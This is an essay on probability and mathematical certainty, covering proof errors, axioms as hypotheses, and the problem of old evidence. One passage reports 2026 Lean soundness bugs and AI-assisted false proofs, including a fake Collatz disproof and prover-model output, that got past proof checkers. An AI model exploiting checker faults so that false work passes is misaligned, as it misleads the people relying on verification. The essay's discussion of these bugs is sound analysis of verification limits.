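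Mathematicians often have good reasons to believe a statement besides its proof. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) argues that they update their beliefs in a broadly Bayesian way long before a proof exists. He appeals to a "no-miracle" principle, roughly that a surprising mathematical statement won't be true without a reason. If a formula holds in the first million cases, there is probably a reason, and a gap in one attempted proof does little to lower that probability.

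Checking also helps. Suppose a second reader catches each wrong step with probability 0.9, never objects to a correct one, and finds nothing wrong. The chance that the proof is flawless then rises from 61% to about 95%. This assumes the reader's oversights are independent of the author's. If both learned the same mistaken lemma from the same textbook, the second reading raises the chance by much less.

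### How sure can anyone be that 53 is prime?

In *Infinite Certainty* (2008), a LessWrong essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a way to judge how small the remaining doubt should be. Someone who is 99.99% sure of a statement should be able to make 10,000 independent statements with equal confidence and be wrong about once. Yudkowsky allows that people might manage this for statements like "2 + 2 = 4", but not for ones like "53 is a prime number", if they have to find a new kind of statement each time. A confidence of 99.9999% means about one error in a million statements, which would take about a year to say at one every 20 seconds for 16 hours a day. The essay says a trillion statements would take a hundred lifetimes, but this is an arithmetical error, since at the same pace they would take about 950,000 years.

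The test depends on which statements count as equally secure. To check that 53 is prime, a person only has to try dividing it by 2, 3, 5 and 7. Someone who does this carefully, twice, may be more reliable than their record on 10,000 unfamiliar problems suggests. This supports reducing the doubt but not eliminating it. In the companion essay *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, Yudkowsky measures belief by the logarithm of the odds, so that each independent piece of evidence adds a fixed amount. Evidence that is 100 times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false adds 20 decibels. Probability 1 is infinitely far up this scale, so no finite amount of such evidence reaches it.

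Yudkowsky says he slightly doubts the claim that 2 + 2 is always exactly 4, but he doesn't mean that arithmetic is approximate. He might change his mind about the claim if, for example, he learned that he had hallucinated or misremembered his earlier experience. He also quotes Rafal Smigrodski, who objects to probability 1 because anyone who assigns it can never take it back.

### Errors in proofs and proof checkers

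Mathematicians have made many mistakes, but examples alone don't establish an error rate. *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks*, an essay on Gwern.net, cites Marin Mersenne's belief that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole published the number's factors, 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. The theorem that Kempe failed to prove, by contrast, was true, so the value of P(φ | not R) varies greatly from case to case.

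One way to reduce human error is to write the proof in a formal language and have a computer check it. In Lean, a widely used program for this, a small core program called the kernel checks every step. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large collaboration that used Lean, explains that a checked proof is only as trustworthy as the kernel's implementation. A soundness bug lets the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, and hence of any statement. The report calls such bugs "rare but not entirely non-existent".

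They became less rare in the summer of 2026. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if one keeps halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Openwall (2026), a computer security project, reports that both the Lean kernel and nanoda, an independently written checker, accepted the disproof. The disproof was worthless, and three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction. According to the developers' account, quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and the fix came an hour after Gopinathan's report.

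The release notes for three versions of Lean cover at least five soundness bugs in under eight weeks. A bug fixed on 22 July was found with the help of an OpenAI model, according to the notes for version 4.32.1 (Lean 2026). The notes for version 4.32.2, dated 28 July, cover the bug behind the Collatz disproof. Version 4.34.0, of 14 September, closed three more routes to a contradiction, two in the kernel and one in the software that runs it. Its notes credit all three to a researcher at OpenAI using the company's internal models. People have also found soundness bugs in many other proof assistants, including Isabelle, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post from the same July.

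Five bugs in eight weeks are weak evidence about the chance that an honest proof is wrong. The three faults fixed in September require deliberately constructed input, which a mathematician writing an ordinary proof would not produce. The bugs matter more when the proof comes from an untrusted source. Two checkers that each miss one bad proof in a million would both miss only one in a trillion if their errors were independent, but that assumption fails when someone searches for proofs that pass both. Kumar's disproof exploited one bug in the kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda, and one of the September faults allowed a false proof that nanoda also accepted.

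A false proof can be accepted without an attack on the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes proofs that a language model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, wrote for a set of competition problems. The proofs triggered a fault in Lean 4.9.0 that made it silently drop the theorem before the kernel had checked anything. A formal statement may also differ from what its author meant, in which case a correct proof proves the wrong theorem. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that AI provers working on two collections of verified programming tasks found 17 faulty entries in one and 6 in the other. The most common fault was incorrect logic in the specification.

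### Christensen's ideal agent

So far the doubt comes from human weakness, and a defender of probability 1 can reply that coherence is a standard for ideal reasoners. Christensen (2007), in *Does Murphy's Law Apply in Epistemology?*, argues that even an ideal reasoner may have to stop short of certainty. He begins with an ordinary person who has proved a theorem of logic, T, and checked the proof several times. Let M be the claim that this person's belief in T is false and results from a cognitive mistake. The argument has four steps.

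1. The person knows that they sometimes reason badly, so they should give M some probability above 0.
2. M entails that T is false.
3. The probability that T is false must therefore be at least as high as the probability of M.
4. So the person should give T a probability below 1.

Yet T is a truth of logic, so coherence requires it to have probability 1. Step 3 of the argument relies on coherence, but only for an obvious entailment.

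Christensen rejects the reverse argument, that since a proof of T is also a proof that M is false, a person with a proof can be certain of T and hence of having made no mistake. In his example, he proves a theorem after having coffee with his friend Jocko, and a trusted colleague then tells him that Jocko has been drugging people's coffee. The drug causes reasoning errors in 99% of people, who notice nothing except sweaty palms. His palms are sweaty. He may belong to the 1% whose proofs are still sound, but it would be irrational to dismiss the warning because of the very proof it calls into question. If the reverse argument could rule out a slight chance of error, it could equally rule out the large chance in this example.

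Christensen asks whether an agent who never makes a logical error, but has limited information about the world, could be certain that her reasoning is perfect. A long record without mistakes doesn't rule out a mistake tomorrow. Feeling clear-headed isn't proof either, since some impairments go unnoticed. The perfection of her reasoning is an ordinary fact about the world, and she lacks conclusive evidence for it.

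She can't reasonably doubt her reliability in general and still be certain of each theorem. Suppose she is only moderately confident in her ability to recognise theorems, but is certain of T₁, T₂ and so on up to T₁₀,₀₀₀. If she keeps track, she can conclude that she has judged 10,000 theorems in a row without error. That would take extraordinary ability, which she doubts she has, or extraordinary luck, which she has no reason to expect. She can't use the theorems themselves to prove her ability, just as a driver can't test a fuel gauge against its own reading. A textbook or another mathematician could provide real evidence, but never enough for certainty.

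Christensen concludes that three ideals conflict: beliefs should respect logic, fit the evidence, and reflect what one believes about one's own reliability on the subject. An agent can satisfy the third only by being less than certain of T, which violates the first. Christensen still regards coherence as an ideal, just as simplicity remains a virtue in a scientific theory even when it conflicts with fit to the data.

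The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has a different picture of ideal rationality, in which an ideal agent doesn't need to reason because she already knows everything that follows from what she knows. She would then have no reasoning steps in which to make an error. Christensen's argument still mostly holds, because even if every theorem seemed as obvious to her as "everything is identical to itself", she could not be certain that no drug was making a falsehood seem obvious.

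### Does the doubt reach the theorem?

The main objection is that any probability below 1 for a theorem is incoherent and exposes its holder to a sure loss. The incoherence also affects ordinary claims, such as those about the weather. Suppose T is a truth of logic, and someone gives "T is false" a probability of 0.01 and "it will rain tomorrow" a probability of 0.5. "T is false or it will rain tomorrow" is logically equivalent to "it will rain tomorrow", so its probability should be 0.5. But its two parts cannot both be true, so its probability should also be their sum, 0.51. Whichever value the person chooses, they break a rule of probability.

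A defender of near-certainty can reply that the doubt is about the claim "I have a correct proof of φ" rather than φ itself. That claim, R in the 500-step example, is about a person and a piece of writing. Logic doesn't guarantee it, so giving it probability 0.99 is coherent, and one could still keep φ at 1.

But by the earlier formula, if P(R) is 0.99 and P(φ) is 1, then P(φ | not R) must also be 1. The person would have to be certain of φ even on the supposition that the proof fails. A logically omniscient agent would be, but someone who believes φ only because of the proof would not, so their doubt about the proof extends to φ.

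The threat of a sure loss doesn't change this, because the Dutch book argument counts only cases in which every theorem holds, and the person isn't sure whether φ is a theorem. This is also why Christensen thinks one shouldn't bet a house against a nickel on a proof. In 1987, Jordan Howard Sobel gave a related argument that an ideal agent must be certain of her own coherence, since otherwise she would pay for a bet that wins only if she is incoherent. Christensen replies that this bet loses because she is in fact coherent, and logic alone doesn't guarantee that she is.

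The incoherence is harder to dismiss, because standard Bayesian updating presupposes coherence and so keeps the probability of T at 1 even after the news about the coffee. Christensen considers borrowing a device that Daniel Garber proposed in 1983, which allows an agent to be unsure of certain logical relations. The person's belief in T would then be the probability that the sentence "T" is true, given that they seem to have a proof and may have been drugged. Christensen doubts that this is enough, because Garber's agent is still certain of every truth of elementary propositional logic, and a drug could spoil those proofs too. The device also depends only on the fact that there seems to be a proof. If one person reasons flawlessly and another blunders to the same conclusion, and both have equal reason to trust themselves, their beliefs come out equally rational. Christensen thinks the careful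 reasoner's belief is more rational.

### Answers drawn at random

The physicist Wolpert and the philosopher Kinney go further and build the possibility of error into a model of mathematics. In *Noisy Deductive Reasoning*, a question consists of a formal system S and a string of symbols φ. The possible answers are that φ is a theorem of S, that S refutes φ, that S leaves φ undecided, and that φ is not a proper formula. A claim is a question together with an answer. A machine that represents the mathematical community keeps a list of open questions and a list of accepted claims. In each round it adds questions, tries to answer some of them, and moves those it has answered to the list of claims. It may also withdraw a claim, whereas the deductive process behind a logical inductor never removes a sentence.

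Chance enters at every stage, so a second run could produce a different body of mathematics. Wolpert and Kinney assume that the probabilities settle down in the long run, and define the probability of an answer v to a question q as

P(v | q) = P(the list contains q with answer v) / P(the list contains q).

For example, if 80% of possible histories settle a question and 79.2% of all histories settle it with "theorem", that answer has probability 0.792 / 0.8, or 0.99.

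Wolpert and Kinney (2022) present a later and more general version in *A Stochastic Model of Mathematics and Science*. Their "stochastic mathematical system" is a random process that produces a finite sequence of claims at each step, with no restrictions on what counts as a question or an answer. They call a mathematician "calibrated" with an oracle, which might be the mathematical community of the far future, if the expected accuracy of the mathematician's answers agrees with the oracle's to within some threshold. In this version, a claim that a mathematician currently accepts has probability 1 for that mathematician, and only unsettled claims have less. So even a model designed around fallible reasoning can represent an accepted proof as certain for the time being.

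The model helps explain why mathematicians trust a theorem more when several arguments support it. Suppose the odds on φ start even, and the community is five times as likely to accept each of three independent arguments if φ is a theorem as if it isn't. If the community accepts all three, the odds rise to 125 to 1, a probability of about 0.992. Accepting more such arguments would bring the probability closer to 1, but it would never reach 1.

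But the model's probabilities describe what mathematicians come to accept, which may be wrong. If every possible history contained the same mistake, the wrong answer would have probability 1. Wolpert and Kinney define a "mistake-free" machine separately. They also assume, for simplicity, that present beliefs match the distribution of far-future answers. This assumption makes the calculations possible, but nobody can check it today.

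In the 2020 model, the formal system S is part of the question "is φ a theorem of S?", so doubt about one of S's axioms doesn't change the answer. Discounting long proofs doesn't account for doubt about the axioms either. An axiom counts as a one-line proof of itself, so at an error rate of 0.001 per step it would get a probability of 0.999, whatever its content.

Better proof checking doesn't remove doubt about the axioms. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that a proof checked in Lean still depends on Lean's type theory, the rules and axioms that Lean's kernel uses to check proofs. The proof guarantees that its theorem is true only if that type theory meets certain conditions. For a theorem stating that every number passes some test a computer can carry out, the type theory must at least be consistent, and for other theorems it must be sound. Fixing the kernel's bugs makes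 it better at checking whether a theorem follows from the type theory, but if one of the axioms were false, even a bug-free kernel would accept the false theorems that follow from it.

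## The case for treating axioms as hypotheses

Even a perfect proof shows only that its theorem follows from the axioms. Someone who doubts the axioms can give them a probability, like any other claim, and believe their consequences conditional on them. Evidence can then raise or lower the probability of the axioms. Scientists often treat physical theories this way, and the view that axioms are hypotheses extends this treatment to mathematics.

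### A protein and two theories

The proposal in *Applications of logical uncertainty* assumes the laws of physics are known, so a biochemist is unsure of a protein's shape only because nobody can finish the calculation. Some biochemists already combine X-ray or radio-wave readings with prior probabilities based on proteins whose shapes they know. If these probabilities came from the laws of physics instead, measuring the protein would reveal what the laws imply without anyone having to finish the calculation.

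A measurement can do this only if the laws are correct. Suppose a biochemist is considering two theories of the forces that fold a protein, T₁ and T₂, and is sure that exactly one of them is right. T₁ has probability 0.7 and T₂ has 0.3. Let φ say that the protein folds into a certain shape. Each theory determines the shape, but the biochemist has only rough approximations to go on, which suggest a probability of 0.5 for φ if T₁ is right and 0.2 if T₂ is. Before any measurement,

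P(φ) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41.

If the protein turns out to have the shape that φ describes, the definition of conditional probability gives

P(T₁ | φ) = (0.7 × 0.5) / 0.41 ≈ 0.85.

Any other shape would have lowered the probability of T₁ to about 0.59. In both cases, the biochemist learns something about the theories without calculating what either one predicts.

The measurement is also evidence about the unfinished calculations. If the biochemist's opinions about the two theories' predictions don't depend on each other or on which theory is right, observing φ raises the probability that T₁ predicts φ from 0.5 to about 0.93. The probability stays below 1 because T₂ may be the correct theory, in which case the shape is not evidence about T₁'s prediction.

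A biochemist who had started with P(T₁) = 1 would instead keep it at 1 after the same measurement and conclude that T₁ certainly predicts φ. If the protein had folded into another shape, the biochemist would have been equally certain that T₁ predicts that shape, so no result can count against the theory as long as nobody has finished the calculation.

Finishing the calculation doesn't help this biochemist much. Suppose T₁ turns out to predict φ, T₂ predicts a different shape, and an instrument with an error rate of one in a thousand shows the shape T₂ predicts. If the probability of T₁ started at 0.7, it falls to about 0.002. If it started at 1, it stays there and the biochemist has to blame the instrument, even after ten more readings with the same result.

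Astronomers faced a similar choice twice in the nineteenth century. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune close to that position. In 1859 Le Verrier reported that Mercury was straying too and proposed another unseen planet, but nobody ever found it. It was reasonable to trust Newton's theory both times, but someone who gave it probability 1 could never have concluded from Mercury's orbit that the theory was wrong.

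A very small doubt is enough to avoid this. Suppose T₁ starts with a probability of 0.999999 and the biochemist measures a series of proteins, each with the same probabilities as the first and independent of the others given either theory. Each protein that fails to fold as φ describes multiplies the odds on T₁ by 0.5/0.8. After 30 failures in a row, T₂ is more likely than T₁.

Assigning T₁ probability 1 also rules out comparing it with T₂. The theories exclude each other, so T₂ gets probability 0 and P(φ | T₂) is undefined. The person who averaged the prices of two logical inductors had to choose a weight, and neither market could provide information for choosing it. The biochemist also has to choose a starting weight, but can then revise it using measurements.

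Statisticians who work with slow computer simulations have combined doubt about what a model implies with doubt about the model itself. A commenter on the 2014 post described emulation, a technique learned from Tony O'Hagan, in which one runs a simulation a few times and fits a random function to the results to estimate its other outputs. The post's author asked whether anyone had used such an estimate as a prior and updated it on measurements, and the commenter couldn't think of a case. Marc Kennedy and O'Hagan had already published a method of this kind in 2001, using one random function for the simulation's unknown outputs and another for the difference between the simulation and reality. It can be hard to tell from the measurements whether a mismatch comes from a badly chosen setting of the simulation or from a fault in the model.

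### From uncertain axioms to theorems

If the axioms are only probable, a theorem that depends on them should not automatically be as secure as a truth of logic, such as "it is raining or it is not raining". How much certainty it can lose depends on the axioms used in its proof. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, illustrates how uncertainty in premises affects a conclusion with a story about a student, John. According to a notice, either Dullard or Bright will give this week's logic lecture. John meets Bright hurrying away, infers that Dullard is lecturing, and goes to the pub. A friend there objects that a valid argument can have very probable premises and an improbable conclusion. In a lottery with a million tickets, each ticket very probably won't win, but together these premises entail that no ticket will win.

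The uncertainty of a proposition, u(φ), is 1 minus its probability. If the premises A₁ to Aₙ together entail C, then

u(C) ≤ u(A₁) + … + u(Aₙ).

Edgington illustrates the case of two premises with broken matches lying lengthwise in a matchbox of length 1. Matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8 add up to 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. Likewise, if two premises have probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, the probability that both are true is at least 0.7, and anything they entail is at least that probable. Adding further premises one at a time gives the general rule that the uncertainty of a conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises that entail it. If John gives each of his two premises a probability of 0.99, he must give his conclusion at least 0.98. In the lottery, a million uncertainties of one in a million add up to 1, so the rule sets no minimum above 0 for the conclusion's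 probability.

Edgington credits Ernest Adams with first recognising the importance of this rule. In 1975, Adams and Levine studied how uncertain a conclusion can be given the uncertainties of its premises. They point out that examples like the lottery need a conclusion that depends on many premises. Most doubts about axioms are less damaging than the doubts in such examples. If a theorem's proof uses five axioms, each with probability 0.98, the theorem's uncertainty is at most 5 × 0.02 = 0.10, so its probability is at least 0.90.

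The guarantee holds whether or not the doubts about the five axioms are independent. If they are, all five axioms are true with probability 0.98⁵, or about 0.904, which is just above the minimum. If the axioms are either all true or all false, the theorem has a probability of at least 0.98. Its probability may be higher than these figures, because the theorem may be true even if some of the axioms are false.

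The earlier argument that certainty about every axiom requires certainty about every theorem covers the special case in which all the uncertainties are 0. When they are above 0, some theorems are more secure than others. A theorem that needs only two of the five axioms has a probability of at least 0.96. If someone finds a second proof that uses only the other three, the theorem can be false only if each group contains a false axiom. If the doubts are independent, the chance of that is about 0.002. Mathematicians therefore have a reason to look for proofs that avoid a disputed axiom, such as the axiom of choice, even when they already have a proof that uses it. A formalism that gives every axiom probability 1 can't represent this gain in security.

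The same rule covers doubts about the proof, because the axioms and the premise that the proof is correct together entail the theorem. A 0.01 chance of a flaw therefore adds 0.01 to the theorem's maximum uncertainty and lowers its minimum probability in the five-axiom example from 0.90 to 0.89.

Edgington states the rule for someone who recognises that the argument is valid, so it doesn't require anyone to be confident of a theorem before seeing a proof. She contrasts test scores with tennis matches. If Mary has a 90% chance of outscoring John in a test, and John has an 80% chance of outscoring Sue, then Mary has at least a 70% chance of outscoring Sue. If the same figures are their chances of winning tennis matches, they imply nothing about a match between Mary and Sue, because Mary can beat John and John can beat Sue while Sue beats Mary. A mathematician without a proof often can't tell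 which of these cases a conjecture resembles.

Adding up the doubt about every axiom of PA or ZFC may be useless, but a theorem inherits doubt only from the finitely many axioms used in its proof.

### Russell and Gödel on evidence for axioms

It is harder to see what could count as evidence for an axiom of pure mathematics. In "The Regressive Method of Discovering the Premises of Mathematics", a paper he read to the Cambridge Mathematical Club on 9 March 1907, Russell argued that people mostly believe the axioms because they believe the theorems. He accepted that deduction from premises is the right way to present mathematics, but said that except in its more advanced parts, people don't come to know it in that order. They were sure that 2 + 2 = 4 long before anyone stated the logical principles from which Russell hoped to derive it, and a large part of the reason for believing the principles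 is that they have such consequences. *The epistemological priority of mathematical principles typically precedes their logical priority*, a set of reading notes on the paper, compares this to the way scientists arrive at laws of nature. In *The Philosophical Importance Of Mathematical Logic*, Russell also says that the conclusions of mathematical logic are more certain than its premises.

In *Principia Mathematica* (1910), Alfred North Whitehead and Russell described this kind of support more exactly. There is good reason to accept an axiom if many nearly indubitable propositions follow from it, if there is no equally plausible way for them to be true without it, and if nothing that is probably false follows from it. These conditions fit the rules of probability well. If a reasoner knows that A entails E, then P(E | A) = 1, and so

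P(A | E) = P(A) / P(E).

For example, if A has probability 0.3 and E has 0.5, learning E raises A's probability to 0.6. The increase is larger when E was less expected, and E is least expected when it would probably be false without A. The condition about false consequences follows from Good's inequality, because A cannot be more probable than anything it is known to entail.

The formula doesn't fit Russell's own example well, because everyone already gives "2 + 2 = 4" a probability of practically 1, and dividing by that changes almost nothing. The new information was that his principles entail it, and finding a derivation is a different kind of evidence from finding that a prediction is true.

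Simple arithmetic also can't help anyone choose between axiom systems that agree on it. If two systems both entail a result, observing that result leaves their relative odds unchanged. Each correct sum therefore supports ZFC plus the continuum hypothesis exactly as much as ZFC plus its negation.

In "What Is Cantor's Continuum Problem?" (1947), Kurt Gödel looked for better evidence for axioms. *On a form of intrinsic optimism in Set Theory* (2025) explains that he began from a form of objectivism, on which the continuum hypothesis is a proper mathematical problem and it is legitimate to search for new axioms to solve it. On this view, if the accepted axioms don't settle the hypothesis, that only means they describe the sets incompletely. Philosophers now divide the reasons for accepting a new axiom into intrinsic and extrinsic justifications. *On Forms of Justification in Set Theory*, by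 Barton, Ternullo and Venturi, describes the first as based on an axiom's intuitive plausibility and the second as based on its desirable consequences. Gödel allowed both kinds. He thought that an axiom with no intuitive appeal might still have so many verifiable consequences, and explain so much, that mathematicians would have to accept it the way physicists accept a well-established theory.

Gödel called consequences of a new axiom "verifiable" if mathematicians can also prove them without it, though with more difficulty. His example was the axioms for the real numbers, which help to prove facts about whole numbers that someone can later confirm by elementary methods. This happened soon afterwards with the prime number theorem, which describes how prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. All known proofs had used calculus with complex numbers until Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős published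 elementary ones in 1949.

This evidence is weaker than the comparison with physics suggests. Suppose a new axiom A entails E, and the old axioms turn out to prove E too. A coherent reasoner who takes the old axioms as given was already certain of E, and so learns nothing about A from the proof. A person who didn't know whether E was provable does learn something, because the old axioms might have refuted E, in which case A would have contradicted them. So the test mainly supports the claim that A is consistent with the old axioms. But if ZFC is consistent, it remains so after adding either the continuum hypothesis or its negation, so this test can't decide between the two.

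Gödel also conjectured that the continuum hypothesis is false, citing several consequences that he found highly implausible. The inference is sound, since someone who gives a known consequence of the hypothesis a probability of 0.1 can't coherently give the hypothesis a higher one. But people may not agree on how probable a consequence is. The set theorist Donald Martin later wrote that some of his colleagues found it hard to see why Gödel's examples were implausible at all. Biochemists who disagree about a protein's shape can measure it, but nobody knows of a comparable way to test these consequences.

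Barton and colleagues argue that the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic justification is neither well demarcated nor precise enough. The disagreement over Gödel's examples gives this criticism some support. A consequence counts for or against an axiom only if people have some view of how plausible the consequence is, and for statements about infinite sets that view often rests on intuition too.

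### Mathematics behind observations

Paul Christiano proposed a more direct connection between axioms and observations in *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics* (2014), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's blog post *New report*, Christiano suggests an algorithm that a computer could run in a reasonable time. It assigns probabilities to sentences of first-order logic, the formal language of PA and ZFC, and updates them on observations. The main technical difficulty is deciding how much logical consistency to require.

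No program can compute a coherent probability assignment over PA, so a reasoner can't be required to be fully consistent. But a reasoner with no consistency requirements could be certain of A and of A → φ and still give φ a probability of 0.1, so its belief in the axioms would have no effect on its predictions. Christiano looks for requirements weak enough for a limited reasoner to meet but strong enough to preserve useful inferences and correct updating.

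A simple example shows how such a compromise can work, though it is not Christiano's algorithm. Suppose a reasoner applies the rules of probability only to a finite list of sentences it has considered. The list includes A, with probability 0.8, and A → B, with probability 1. The rules then require B to have probability at least 0.8. If B entails φ only through a long derivation that is not on the list, φ may still have probability 0.5. Observing that B is false would reduce the probability of A to 0, so the reasoner can test its axioms through the consequences it knows about. When it finds the derivation and adds B → φ to the list with probability 1, it must raise the probability of φ or lower its confidence in A and B.

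MIRI's later announcement *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* describes two properties that MIRI's researchers wanted. The probabilities should respect logical relationships and approach a coherent assignment over a theory such as PA, and they should be sensible guesses before a proof is available, as Good wanted for the digits of π. The researchers had achieved each property separately but had difficulty achieving both at once. Logical induction later combined them, but it treats its axioms as fixed background.

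Christiano's report also describes the subject matter of mathematical theories as "latent structure constraining physical observations". In statistics, a latent variable is not observed directly but explains a pattern in the observations. A doctor who sees a fever, a rash and an unusual blood count may infer an infection that explains all three. A theory of numbers can similarly explain patterns in calculator displays, sums done on paper and piles of pebbles. Someone who believes the theory expects these to agree, so their agreement is evidence for it.

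The simplest case is a single mathematical fact. Suppose someone thinks a large number has an even chance of being prime, and runs a program that gives the right answer 99% of the time for primes and non-primes alike. If the program reports that the number is prime, the probability rises to 0.99. The words on the screen are evidence because they depend on whether the number is prime.

Observations can also be evidence against axioms, though other explanations usually remain much more probable. Someone might think there is a one in a million chance that two calculators have the same fault, and a one in a billion chance that the usual axioms of arithmetic are false. If both calculators then display 54 as the answer to 7 × 8, the fault is still a thousand times more likely than false axioms, even if either would explain the display equally well. The axioms keep a probability of about 0.999.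 If a technician then finds the fault, most of the remaining doubt about the axioms disappears. Arithmetic may seem immune to observation because there is nearly always a more probable explanation than false axioms, and this can be so even if its axioms have a probability below 1.

The account works much better for arithmetic than for the continuum hypothesis. Set theorists have shown that adding either the hypothesis or its negation to ZFC doesn't allow anyone to prove new statements of arithmetic. The two systems therefore make the same predictions about calculations, so calculations can't provide evidence for or against the hypothesis, though it may still be true or false, as Gödel believed.

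### Can anyone doubt a stipulation?

Many mathematicians would object that the axioms of pure mathematics are stipulations and make no claim that could be false. The group axioms, for instance, define a group as a collection of things with a way of combining any two of them that obeys a few simple rules. Doubting these axioms makes as little sense as doubting that bachelors are unmarried. A theorem of group theory holds for every group, so it doesn't depend on the axioms being true of anything in particular.

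The objection is right about group theory, so not every axiom is a hypothesis. But a definition doesn't determine what fits it. Someone can be wrong about whether the rotations of a cube form a group, or can stipulate axioms that nothing satisfies because they contradict one another. Similarly, Euclid's axioms can define Euclidean space, but the claim that they fit the paths of light rays is a further one and has an ordinary probability.

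The axioms of PA can also serve as a definition, but people use them to reason about the numbers they count with and the programs they run. Suppose PA proved that a certain program never stops, but the program stopped after a week, and nobody could find a fault in the computer or the proof. Saying that PA was true by definition would be no defence, because a prediction based on it would still have been wrong.

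For the continuum hypothesis, the reply depends on what sets are. Gödel could treat it as a hypothesis because he thought it described something that exists independently of the axioms. Others think there are several equally good conceptions of a set, and that the continuum hypothesis is true on some of them and false on others. On that view, there is no single proposition that could have a probability of 0.6, though people can still be unsure what each version of set theory implies and whether it is consistent.

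## The case for treating "follows from the axioms" as uncertain

When Russell derived 2 + 2 = 4 from his logical principles, he learned that the principles entail it, but nothing new about the sum itself. To represent what he learned, a reasoner needs a probability for the entailment, separate from the probabilities of the axioms and the theorem.

Physics has a better documented case. By the end of the nineteenth century, astronomers knew that the point where Mercury comes closest to the sun moves forward by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory can explain. In 1913 Albert Einstein and Michele Besso calculated this extra movement from an early version of Einstein's theory of gravitation and got only about 18 seconds. In November 1915 Einstein derived the full 43 seconds from the final equations of general relativity, and his confidence in them rose sharply, although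 nobody had made a new observation of Mercury.

### The problem of old evidence

On the usual Bayesian definition, evidence E confirms a theory T if P(T | E) is greater than P(T). Let T be general relativity and E the extra movement of Mercury's orbit. If physicists in 1915 were already certain of E, then P(T and E) = P(T), and so

P(T | E) = P(T) / 1 = P(T).

By this definition, E does not support T. The philosopher Clark Glymour made this objection in 1980, and it became known as the problem of old evidence. He pointed out that scientists often support theories with evidence that was already known. Copernicus relied on observations made over thousands of years, and Newton argued for universal gravitation from laws that Kepler had established well before.

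Making E slightly uncertain barely helps. If T entails E, then P(T | E) = P(T)/P(E), so when P(T) is 0.4 and P(E) is 0.999, learning E raises the probability of T only to about 0.4004. Einstein's confidence surely increased by more than that.

In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), the philosopher Daniel Garber separates the question of why Einstein's confidence in his theory rose from the question of why Mercury's orbit is still good evidence for it today, when the orbit no longer raises any physicist's confidence. We can answer the second question by asking how much the orbit would raise the theory's probability if nobody had known about the orbit. But a claim about what would have happened in other circumstances doesn't explain why Einstein's confidence actually rose.

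Garber's explanation is that Einstein discovered a logical relation. A theorist who designs T to entail E, and knows from the start that it does, should not become more confident in T by pointing this out later. But if a theorist arrives at T in some other way and only then finds that it entails E, the discovery can raise their confidence. A logically omniscient reasoner never makes such a discovery, because they see all the consequences of a theory as soon as they consider it.

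Bayesians had mostly accepted logical omniscience as a harmless idealization in accounts of learning from experience. If Garber is right, it distorts even those accounts. He also finds it absurd to hold people to a stricter standard in logic than elsewhere. In his example, not knowing the smallest prime above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

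### Garber's construction

Coherence forbids bets that lose in every possible state of the world, so its requirements depend on which states count as possible. If the states are complete, consistent descriptions in a language rich enough for all of science, then T entails E in all of them or in none, and coherence again requires logical omniscience. Garber compares a Bayesian who works with such a language to someone building a scientific robot, and proposes a "hand-held calculator" instead. Its user enters only the sentences relevant to the problem, and the calculator treats each one as a unit with no internal structure.

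The LessWrong post *Does Probability Theory Require Deductive or Merely Boolean Omniscience?* reaches a similar view without mentioning Garber. It points out that someone predicting the colour of a ball drawn from an urn needs to give probability 1 only to truth-functional tautologies, such as "the ball is white or it is not white", and not to Fermat's last theorem. A commenter objected with a case from Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that treats every computer program as a hypothesis about the data. One of these programs searches for a counterexample to Fermat's theorem and prints the observed data only if it finds one, so knowing what the program predicts requires knowing whether the theorem is true. A reasoner can therefore often avoid mathematics by leaving it out of the language when the list of hypotheses is short, but not when it includes every hypothesis.

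Garber's construction has four steps.

1. Start with ordinary sentences such as T and E, and everything that can be built from them with "and", "or" and "not".
2. For each pair of these sentences, add a new one, such as "T entails E". Treat it as atomic, so that the rules of probability take no account of the T and E inside it.
3. Count every way of assigning true or false to the atomic sentences as a possible state. Coherence then requires probability 1 only for truth-functional tautologies, and "T entails E" may have any probability.
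4. Give no probability to states in which T is true, T entails E, and E is false.

The last step is meant to give the new sentence its meaning. Written as an equation, it is

P(T and E and "T entails E") = P(T and "T entails E").

This condition is modelled on modus ponens, which lets us infer E from T and "T entails E". Anyone who satisfies it and becomes certain that T entails E must also be certain of the material conditional T → E. If E then turns out to be false, T must be false too.

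Garber proves that this condition leaves room for doubt about entailments. At least one coherent assignment satisfies it and gives every entailment sentence a probability strictly between 0 and 1, except those in which a tautology entails a contradiction, which must get 0.

### Learning that general relativity entails Mercury's orbit

Suppose a physicist is certain of E and gives T a probability of 0.4. The physicist hasn't finished the derivation, but gives "T entails E" a probability of 0.5 if T is true and 0.3 if it is false. These illustrative numbers fix the whole table:

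| | T entails E | T does not entail E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T is true | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| T is false | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

When the physicist completes the derivation, they condition on "T entails E" as they would on an observation:

P(T | T entails E) = 0.20 / 0.38 ≈ 0.53.

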